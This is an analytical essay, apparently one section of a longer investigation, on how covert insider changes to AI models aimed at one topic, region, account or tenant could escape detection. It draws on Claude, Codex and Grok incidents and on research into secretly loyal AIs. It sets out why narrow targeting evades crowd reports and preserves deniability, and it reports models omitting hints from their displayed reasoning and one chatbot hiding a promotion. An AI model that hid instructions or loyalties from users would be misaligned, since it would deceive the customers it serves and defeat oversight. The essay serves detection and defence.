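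Faults at Anthropic suggest that noise in user feedback can make real problems hard to recognize. Anthropic wrote that the first reports of its 2025 faults in Claude were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the same difficulty in 2026, when three changes affected different slices of traffic at different times and together looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Counting reports separately for each slice might have shown three clearer patterns.

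### Who can reproduce the odd answer

The model counts only first reports, but crowd detection also needs other people to confirm them. The number of people who can confirm a report depends on the kind of target, and it can differ greatly between two changes that affect the same number of users.

If the insider targets a topic, anyone who asks about it can reproduce the answer. Suppose a bookkeeper posts that the model keeps recommending the same accounting program. Every reader can ask the model the same question from their own account, wherever they live and whatever plan they have. Companies that make rival programs have strong reasons to do so. But as with a global change, nobody on the service has an unaffected account to compare with.

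If the insider targets a region, only people with access there can reproduce the altered answer, and they need someone elsewhere to provide a normal one. Both groups are large, but their members have to find each other. Users who compare answers only within the region will see the same behavior, and may conclude that the model is meant to work that way. Someone who travels, or a company with offices in two countries, is better placed to notice. If most of the region's users write in a language that few people elsewhere read, each group can publish its answers without the other seeing them.

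If the insider targets a single account, only its holder can reproduce the altered answer. Everyone else who tries will fail, and will reasonably suspect a fluke, a misunderstanding or a doctored screenshot. The more people try, the weaker the holder's case appears, even though a targeted change would produce these same failures. The failures would help an investigator who already suspected targeting, because they show that other accounts get a different answer.

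If the insider targets one tenant, such as a bank, only its staff can reproduce the altered answers. An employee who gets an odd answer may ask a colleague to try the same question. A similar answer rules out a fluke, but it also makes the oddity look like the model's normal behaviour. If they suspect interference, they may blame the bank's own administrators, who can often adjust the model's settings. They may also be unable to ask outsiders, because their prompts can contain client information and their contracts can forbid them to discuss the bank's systems. Their best check is to compare answers from accounts inside and outside the bank, using a question that contains nothing confidential.

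A tenant's reports may not reach the provider. The owner of an organisation on one of Claude's Team or Enterprise plans can switch off members' ability to send thumbs ratings to Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes the same switch for organisations that use the Console, Anthropic's site for API customers. An organisation may have good privacy reasons to switch ratings off, but r is then zero for that channel, and the provider will get no signal there however long it waits. The bank can still complain through its account manager, but somebody at the bank has to collect employees' observations first.

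Suppose someone posts an odd answer, and ten readers, drawn at random from all the service's users, try to reproduce it. Assume for simplicity that everyone the change affects gets the odd answer every time. If the change targets a topic, all ten succeed. If it targets a region with 1% of users, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is in that region, in which case they all reply that they got a normal answer. If it targets an account or a tenant, all ten will almost certainly fail. Even if the topic and region changes each produced one report a day, the first report about the topic would be confirmed within minutes, while the first report about the region would probably be dismissed.

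A post about an odd answer in a local language or on a local forum will mostly reach people from that region, who will confirm it. That helps with reproducing the answer, but few outsiders will see the post and be able to say that the answer is unusual. The number of people who can get a normal answer for comparison matters as much as the number who can get the odd one, so a useful estimate should count the two groups separately.

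### What the estimate leaves out

The model gives every user the same small, independent chance of noticing and reporting, so it leaves out how one report can cause others. Once somebody has posted that the AI favours an accounting program, readers know what to look for, and both v and r go up. When users suspected in spring 2026 that Claude had got worse, they swapped anecdotes, test results and prompts on X, GitHub and Reddit to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). This effect helps most in detecting a global change, because any reader of the post can look for the change and report it too.

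Rumours spread in the same way, and they make the number of complaints vary more from day to day. Suppose the 400 baseline complaints arrive in 40 bursts of ten, because the first complaint in each burst prompts nine more. The average is still 400 a day, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 63. The global change's 100 extra reports would be only 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the staff could easily put them down to chance.

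The model also gives every report the same weight, although one expert can tell an investigator more than thousands of casual users. During the same dispute over Claude, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD published a critical analysis that was widely shared. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that the analysis drew on 6,852 saved sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are Claude's requests to use other software. The model would count it as a single complaint, even though someone with records like these can compare the service with its own past. Anthropic credited the fixes to users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

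Whether a small group of users notices a change depends partly on whether it happens to include an expert who keeps systematic records of the model's answers. If one user in 10,000 does this, the whole service has 1,000 such people, the region of 100,000 users has ten, and a tenant with 200 seats has about a 2% chance of having even one. Most tenants would therefore be less likely to notice than the average for tenants of their size suggests, while the few with an expert would be much more likely to. A customer can improve its odds cheaply by assigning one employee to save answers to a fixed set of questions.

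The formula also treats each day as a fresh chance for each user to notice, ignoring the mixed effects of time. Some people will notice after the fifth identical recommendation, but others will get used to it, and anyone who joined after the change has never seen the service without it. A long waiting time such as 3,600 days therefore means "probably never" rather than a predicted date of discovery.

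Finally, the estimate counts reports but doesn't account for how serious they are. If a hospital's model recommends a dangerous dose and a patient dies, the hospital will investigate even if the model gave that advice only once. But serious harm helps reveal the change only when somebody can connect the harm to the model's answer. A bank that buys slightly worse software because of a covertly biased recommendation loses money every year, with no incident to investigate.

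## What happened when a change reached only some users or questions

If the estimate above is right, a change that reaches 1% of users should be far harder to catch than one that reaches everyone. Five episodes from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough check. Most were faults or policies that the company had announced. Only one looks like the work of an insider, an xAI employee who added an instruction to Grok without approval in February 2025. The others are still useful evidence because users saw only odd or disappointing answers and had to work out for themselves whether anything had changed.

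### Claude in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once, and ordinary requests sent to them got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

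Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late that month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. For about three weeks, the company had relevant complaints but struggled to tell them apart from the usual ones.

Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The company's privacy controls protect users from prying staff, but they also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users had not sent in as feedback. This kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the fault.

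Heavy users were more likely to encounter the fault than the 0.8% figure suggests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A programmer can send dozens of requests in a day. If each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of encountering the fault at least once, because 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ is about 0.30. The real 30% also includes the much worse days at the end of August, so this calculation only illustrates how a fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users.

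The fault also affected users unevenly because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others had none. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory. Sticky routing can look a lot like deliberate targeting to an investigator, because two colleagues with the same plan could ask the same question and get answers of consistently different quality.

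Customers who bought Claude through other companies' clouds encountered the fault much less often. On Amazon Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it was less than 0.0004%, or fewer than one request in 250,000, so most Vertex customers could have tested the model for weeks without encountering the fault. Vertex could therefore have provided normal answers for comparison.

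Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day the affected share began to rise from 0.8% to 16%, and Anthropic fixed the fault six days later. But two other faults overlapped with this one, so this isn't a controlled test of how scope affects detection.

One of them, which began on 25 August and affected Sonnet 4 and two Opus models, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. Anthropic identified it and reversed it on 2 September. The other, introduced on 25 or 26 August, sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token. It affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic reversed that change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September,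 after noticing user reports that matched the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

The stray characters took eight days to fix and the misrouting took 30, which fits the idea that users and staff catch conspicuous faults sooner. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because Anthropic was already investigating a few days after the stray characters appeared. Even when complaints spiked, its staff did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which looked like standard maintenance.

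All three faults struck many unrelated customers and made the answers worse, whereas a covert change aimed at one bank might do neither.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, users complained that Claude Code had got worse again, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three official changes. None of them affected the API, so an auditor who tested Claude only through the API that spring would have missed them.

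The first change, on 4 March, lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which roughly controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Anthropic wanted to cut delays that were so long the program seemed to have frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. The second, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, after 15 days. The third, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's messages and lasted four days.

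Each change affected a different group of users. The lower effort affected people who hadn't chosen their own setting, and the deletion bug affected people who took long breaks. The length limit also affected users of the new Opus 4.7 model, which the earlier two changes had not. Users who compared their experiences were therefore often describing different problems. They also had reason to suspect that they weren't all getting the same product, because Anthropic's head of growth said that a separate change to its subscription plans was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups (Fortune, 2026).

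Anthropic had announced the lower default effort in a dialog box inside the program, but some users still missed it. One wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that they learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived" and they lost perhaps a day's work. Users will presumably overlook many changes that a company doesn't announce, since some overlooked this one.

The deletion bug is the most worrying of the three for a provider's safety staff. It got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the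 cause, although it had made the change itself and could read all the code.

When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 needed access to several related code repositories to find it. AI reviewers might therefore catch some changes before they reach users, but only if those changes go through review.

The bug also forced the system to reprocess text that it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Someone watching for hidden changes should record speed, cost and token counts as well as answers, because whoever makes a change may overlook its effect on cost.

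The length limit is the closest of the three to what an insider might do, because it was a short addition to a system prompt. Anthropic had tested the new text for several weeks and found no decline. Its staff found the harm only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They were already searching for faults by then, so the four days are weak evidence of how long such a line would last when nobody was looking for a problem. They also knew which lines were in the prompt, which customers usually don't.

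### One user's records of 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose analysis circulated widely during this dispute, filed it as a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the complaint came from an account called StellarAccident, which readers soon connected to Laurenzo.

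The underlying sessions may belong to someone else. benvanik (2026) published an analysis with the same counts, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and wrote that Claude had produced it from benvanik's own data. A Hacker News user called noxa also claimed to have written the report and linked to benvanik's files.

The best measures describe what Claude did and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the results. For example, the analysis counted how often Claude read a file before editing it, as a careful programmer does.

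| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted Claude, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The differences are large and all in the same direction, but they come from one user, whose work was also changing. In February, benvanik usually ran one to three sessions at once. In early March, this grew to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Judging by the percentages, the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, while each later period contains more than 14,000. The baseline was also unsteady, since Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the last week of January and 6.3 the week after, both before the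 supposed decline.

Even so, the heavier workload can't easily explain the whole fall. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit by the week of 16 February, before benvanik started running many more sessions.

Another of the report's numbers is less convincing. The user wrote a script to detect when Claude tried to stop early, asked for permission needlessly or blamed existing problems. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so it may not have been running before then.

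The report also includes an estimate of the length of Claude's reasoning. Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning in early March, so the estimate used the length of a coded signature that the software still attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk by about 67% by late February, before the hiding began. benvanik suspected that the hiding and the decline were connected, because users complained independently on 8 March, the day the hidden share passed half.

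Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April, about four hours after *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* was posted on Hacker News. Cherny wrote that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and did not reduce how much the model thought. The saved files no longer contained the reasoning, so when Claude analysed them, it might have wrongly concluded that the model had thought less. Cherny offered two other explanations for shorter reasoning. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

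Cherny's point about the display is a fair objection to the theory about hiding, but it doesn't affect the count of files read per edit, which doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is visible. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits the dates better than any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed, all of which came after the sharpest part of the fall. But only the timing matches, and the report's author did not accept this explanation. In the same thread as Cherny's reply, noxa wrote that the shallow thinking persisted with adaptive thinking off and effort at the maximum, and accused Anthropic of silently limiting subscribers. Anthropic's account later that month mentions no such limit, and outsiders can't check either claim.

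Another user then sent Cherny five sessions. Anthropic's records confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment company's software. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results.

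So the customer's records were good evidence that something had changed and roughly when, but much weaker evidence of why. Ruling out the effort setting required the provider's own records, which the provider checked only after someone had supplied specific sessions. Customers' records are also easy to lose. Most of benvanik's January logs were gone by the time of the analysis, and noxa warned that Claude Code deletes old sessions after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting.

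### Codex accounts sent to an older model

In February 2026, OpenAI began answering certain accounts with a different model as part of an official safety policy, and at least some of the people affected found out for themselves. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex for its programming tool, Codex. It considered this model its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was restricting high-risk security uses and starting a trusted-access programme for vetted professionals.

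OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that screened for signs of suspicious activity and a system that sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. Some checks applied to a whole account, so a flagged customer could lose access to the newer model until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

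On the afternoon of 12 February, a customer who had been using Codex since that morning found that it suddenly became slower and felt "very different". They turned on detailed logs, where the model for a completed response was listed as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, although they had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. They posted this on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) and asked whether others were seeing the same thing.

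By the customer's account, the search took less than a day. It went quickly because the change affected the speed, the feel of the answers and the model's name all at once. Other flagged users could confirm that the same thing was happening to them by looking up the model's name in their own logs, without having to reproduce any answers.

The customer later verified their identity with OpenAI, but the rerouting came back. They noticed quickly because they had learned what the older model felt like.

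OpenAI began notifying users after some of the rerouting had already happened. When OpenAI wrote its page, only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a message about a switch, and the company promised to add the message to its other Codex apps within days. A user's post in the OpenAI forum discussion *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes what appears to be an official text with a similar promise. According to the same post, API customers would receive an error message if OpenAI withdrew their access. An error is far easier to notice than an answer from a slightly weaker model, so two customers flagged for the same reason could have had very different chances of finding out.

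Many users complained that OpenAI had flagged them wrongly. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collects reports from February to April, including one from someone entering a machine-learning competition and another from someone tidying up the interface of their own program. OpenAI staff thanked one of the users and said the report would help tune the classifier. A commenter replying to usefulposter on Hacker News wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some accounts and that OpenAI had apparently fixed it, but the comment was not a statement from OpenAI.

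OpenAI says only that it expected the policy to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and appears never to have published the number of accounts affected. A share of traffic doesn't show how the effect was spread across accounts. If 0.1% of traffic went to the older model, every customer could have had one request in a thousand sent there, or one customer in a thousand could have had all of their requests sent there. The account-level checks make the second possibility more realistic for at least part of the traffic. People who write login systems or study malware were probably much more exposed than OpenAI's phrase suggests.

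When users complained that their Codex allowances were running out too fast, OpenAI found that its fraud-prevention systems had wrongly limited some of their accounts. Those users couldn't tell, because a mistaken restriction on one account looks the same to its user as a change to everyone's allowance.

Even when users could see that OpenAI had locked them out, they could wait weeks to learn why. In autumn 2026, some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse" after using it to reverse-engineer the software in their own devices. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* dates the first reports of bans to 12 October. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

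The February rerouting was an easy case in one respect, because the logs contained the correct model name. If an insider kept the same model and added a line to its system prompt for a few accounts, the name in the logs would not change, and the answers might not be slower.

### Grok and questions about its owner

Two incidents involving xAI's Grok in 2025 were limited by topic, so users could reproduce them from any account.

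On 23 February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and read the reasoning it displayed before answering. The reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. This instruction kept Grok from naming either of them. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. He said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without checking with anyone at the company, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

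If that account is right, this is the closest example here of a covert change by an insider. The employee used their access to edit the system prompt without approval, and the edit affected only a narrow set of questions. It isn't clear how long the instruction was in place, but if it was added no earlier than Grok 3's launch on 17 February, users found it within a week.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI chose not to hide its prompts from users. This openness did let users confirm their suspicion almost at once, but they also knew what to ask about. Musk owned the company, Trump was president, and many people were keen to catch Grok protecting either of them. An instruction to ignore bad reviews of an accounting program would have been just as easy to reproduce, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to look for it.

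In July 2025, users of the newly launched Grok 4 saw it search for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok showed that it was searching X for Musk's posts on the conflict, then answered "Israel". Other users saw the same kind of search, though not every time, and one saw Grok look up its own earlier statements instead.

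This probably wasn't a secret instruction, though it looked even more like one than the February case did. Willison examined the system prompt and found nothing telling Grok to consult Musk. He thought the most likely explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July and changed the prompt to stop the behaviour. An investigator who blamed an insider on the basis of the searches alone would probably have made a false accusation.

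In both cases, users learned more from the model's displayed work than from its answers. A reader can learn nothing about Musk from the one-word answer "Israel", and might take a list of misinformation spreaders that omits Musk and Trump for an ordinary editorial judgement.

Users can't always rely on displayed reasoning. Claude Code stopped showing it by default in March 2026, although users could turn summaries back on. Displayed reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. A commenter replying to bcherny quoted research in which Anthropic gave models hints and confirmed that they had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. If models treat hidden instructions similarly, a user who finds nothing suspicious in one reading of the reasoning has learned fairly little.

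### How the cases compare

| Case | What it reached | Time to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | About three weeks until an investigation, 30 days until a fix | More frequent and persistent complaints |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Users who kept the default setting | Announced at once; complaints soon after; 34 days until reversal | The announcement, then users' feedback |
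| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | Over a week to find the cause, 15 days until a fix | Users' reports, then an internal search |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models | Four days, during an existing investigation | Staff removing prompt lines one at a time |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | Accounts or requests flagged for cyber risk | Less than a day for one customer | Slower answers, then the model's name in the logs |
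| Grok's instruction on sources, February 2025 | Questions about who spreads misinformation | Unknown; within a week of Grok 3's launch | Displayed reasoning |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts, July 2025 | Some requests for its opinion on controversial subjects | Within days of launch | Displayed searches |

Changes that reached fewer users or questions did not always take longer to notice. The Codex customer discovered in less than a day a change that OpenAI expected to affect very little traffic, while a fault that affected almost a third of Claude Code users lasted a month. A visible sign, such as a model's name or a displayed search, seems to have mattered more than the number of people affected. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are just seven rows and they cover very different kinds of cases.

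The larger problem is that the table contains only changes that somebody discovered. If insiders made 100 global changes and 100 changes to single tenants, and users found 90 of the global changes and one of the single-tenant changes, a table of known cases would have 91 rows, and only one would concern a tenant. A reader could easily conclude that insiders rarely target tenants, although half the changes in this example did.

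The discovery times have the same bias. A table compiled in late 2026 can't include a change from 2025 that users will first notice in 2030, so it leaves out the slowest discoveries and its average looks too short. These users were also unusual. Many were programmers who could read logs, or people on X who wanted to embarrass Grok's owner, and both groups publish what they find. Hospital staff or bank loan officers might take much longer to find the same change, and might not tell anyone outside their organization.

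None of the rows describes a secret change made for a single tenant. This would be true whether nobody had ever made such a change or several people had without being caught.

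## What an insider gains and loses by narrowing the target

There is no known case of a secret change made for a single customer, so an investigator can't say from experience how likely one is. They can still ask whether making one would make sense to an insider. Narrowing a change affects its reach, which is how many decisions it can influence and how important they are. It also requires precision, because the rule has to pick out the right people. Finally, it affects deniability, which is how easily someone could explain the change as a fault or an ordinary product decision if it were discovered.

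### Fewer decisions, but larger ones

Most chats with a model are low-stakes, so a change usually has to reach many of them to have much effect. A single customer's decision can be important enough to be an exception.

Suppose 100,000 people a day ask a model about accounting software, and a hidden instruction raises the share told to buy a particular program from 30% to 40%. That makes 10,000 extra recommendations a day. If one in 20 leads to a $200 purchase, the instruction shifts $100,000 in sales a day. It also prompts about one report a day, by the earlier estimate.

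Now suppose the instruction affects only a bank with 200 employees, which spends 50 days choosing a $20 million computer system and consults the model throughout. If the instruction raises the favoured supplier's chance of winning from 30% to 40%, it shifts $2 million in expected sales to that supplier.

| Over 50 days | Everyone who asks about accounting software | One bank choosing a system |
|---|---|---|
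| Expected sales shifted | $5 million | $2 million |
| Expected reports | 50 | 0.1 |
| Sales shifted per expected report | $100,000 | $20 million |

The wider change shifts more money, but the narrow one shifts 200 times as much for each report it risks. These numbers are invented and probably overstate the narrow change's advantage. A bank spending $20 million will have competing bids, consultants and a committee, so the model's advice may matter much less than assumed. If it raises the supplier's chance by only one percentage point, the narrow change shifts just $200,000, which is still 20 times as much per report as the wider change.

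Safety staff who rank threats by the number of users affected would therefore put the bank near the bottom of the list, which is probably a mistake.

### When the customer is the Pentagon

In September 2026, a US appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its AI models can be a security risk for one customer, the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War.

The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. A supporting memo warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour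 during military operations.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. It won the first case in August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin based her decision partly on what Anthropic could do to Claude Gov, the special models that the Pentagon uses. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that staff send to it. Anthropic can change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

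The government changed its argument as these facts came out. On 17 March, the official who wrote the memo said Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, the same official discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers then warned of a "poisoned" update. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, but Lin was not persuaded that it applied. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

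The appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way, two to one, under a broader law that covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

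The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Both rulings may still change. Axios reported in August that the government was likely to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

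Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly changed anything, and the dispute concerned a declared policy, so the case isn't evidence that insiders target customers. It does show how much one customer can matter. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to secure AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according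 to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But a customer can respond that way only to a restriction it knows about, so this option doesn't protect it from a covert change.

The most useful part of the dispute for an investigator is the description of how the Pentagon runs Claude. A customer whose copy of the model runs beyond the supplier's reach avoids most of the risk that the supplier's staff will tamper with the serving layer. It still has to trust each new version, but it can test a version before using it, and the version won't change afterwards. A bank that uses the supplier's hosted service has neither protection.

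Lin also said that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. This counted in Anthropic's favour because it meant the company was no riskier than its competitors, but it isn't very reassuring for the suppliers' customers.

### The cost of picking out one customer

An insider who changes the model for everyone doesn't need to know anything about individual users. To influence the bank's purchase, an insider has to know that the bank is making one, that its staff will consult the model, and which accounts they use. Few people at a provider are likely to know all of this. Someone who negotiates contracts may know about the purchase but be unable to edit the serving layer, and an engineer who can edit it may not know about the purchase. An investigator who suspects a targeted change can therefore look for people who had both the access and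 the knowledge, often a much shorter list than everyone with access.

The rule must also identify the bank's users, and when the target is small, a rough method can affect far more people outside it than inside. Suppose a rule uses the content of a question to identify bank employees, and it picks up 95% of the bank's 200 employees but also 1% of the service's 10 million other users. It then affects 190 people at the bank and about 100,000 people outside it. On the earlier assumptions, those outsiders would submit about one report a day, so a change meant for one tenant would be about as noticeable as one made for a whole region.

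A rule tied to the bank's account has no such spillover, but it leaves a condition in the code or settings that refers to that customer. Somebody can find that condition years later, even if nobody ever noticed an odd answer, unless the insider has quietly removed it. Tamper-resistant records of changes matter for this reason.

Exact rules can also miss some of their targets. Any of the bank's employees who use personal accounts, or reach the same model through another company's cloud, would get normal answers, and an employee who used both a work and a personal account could notice the difference. Rules can also apply too broadly, as the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa probably did.

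### Deniability before and after discovery

Before anyone finds the rule, a narrow change is easy to explain away, because a few odd answers that nobody outside the bank can reproduce look like chance. Even a clear pattern can have an innocent cause. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, because the agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. An official might have thought that someone had singled the agency out, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

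An insider who narrows a change lowers the chance of discovery but makes discovery much more damaging, because a narrow rule is hard to pass off as a bug. A bug can send a bank's requests to the wrong server, but it doesn't produce an instruction telling the model to favour one supplier whenever that bank asks.

More people can measure a broad, mild bias than a narrow one, but finding the instruction behind it may reveal little about why it was added, because companies constantly tell their models what to emphasise. xAI said an employee had added Grok's instruction about misinformation in an attempt to help, and that may well be true. The same explanation would be hard to believe if the instruction had applied only to one newspaper's account.

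A condition that names a customer doesn't by itself prove wrongdoing, however, because providers often have legitimate reasons to treat one organisation differently. The bank is well placed to settle the matter, since it can say whether it asked for the rule. If neither the bank nor any manager at the provider knows why the rule exists, very few innocent explanations remain.

### How far the research on secret loyalties applies

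*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) sorts loyalties trained into a model's weights along two dimensions, using a diagram from a research agenda by Kwon and colleagues. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty shows itself. At the narrow end, it appears only after a particular password; at the broad end, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation. Action breadth is how far the model adapts its actions to the situation instead of following a fixed plan. A model with narrow action breadth might always produce one particular output, while one with broad action breadth does whatever it judges will serve the loyalty.

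The same grid can hold changes to the serving layer:

| | Fixed action | The model decides what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Active for one bank | Recommends a certain program when the bank's staff ask about accounting | Favours a certain company in anything the bank's staff ask |
| Active for everyone | Recommends the program to every user who asks about accounting | Favours the company in any conversation |

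Activation breadth is close to what this investigation calls scope, so the concept applies well here. The main difference is what can trigger the change. A trained model can react only to what it reads, so a model with a loyalty aimed at the bank has to recognise the bank from the text. Serving software also has the account details, which makes exact targeting easier. But a serving-layer rule is also much easier to inspect, because it is text or code that a colleague can read, while a trained trigger is spread across billions of numbers that researchers still struggle to interpret.

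Action breadth carries over less well. A filter or routing rule does one fixed thing, while a hidden instruction can leave the details to the model but works only if the model follows it. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty is dangerous only if the model is loyal, conceals its loyalty, and is capable enough to act on it. An insider who only adds an instruction depends on how the model already responds when told to favour someone and keep quiet. Grok's displayed reasoning revealed its instruction in February 2025, whereas the chatbot in the bookshop experiment hid its promotion from most people.

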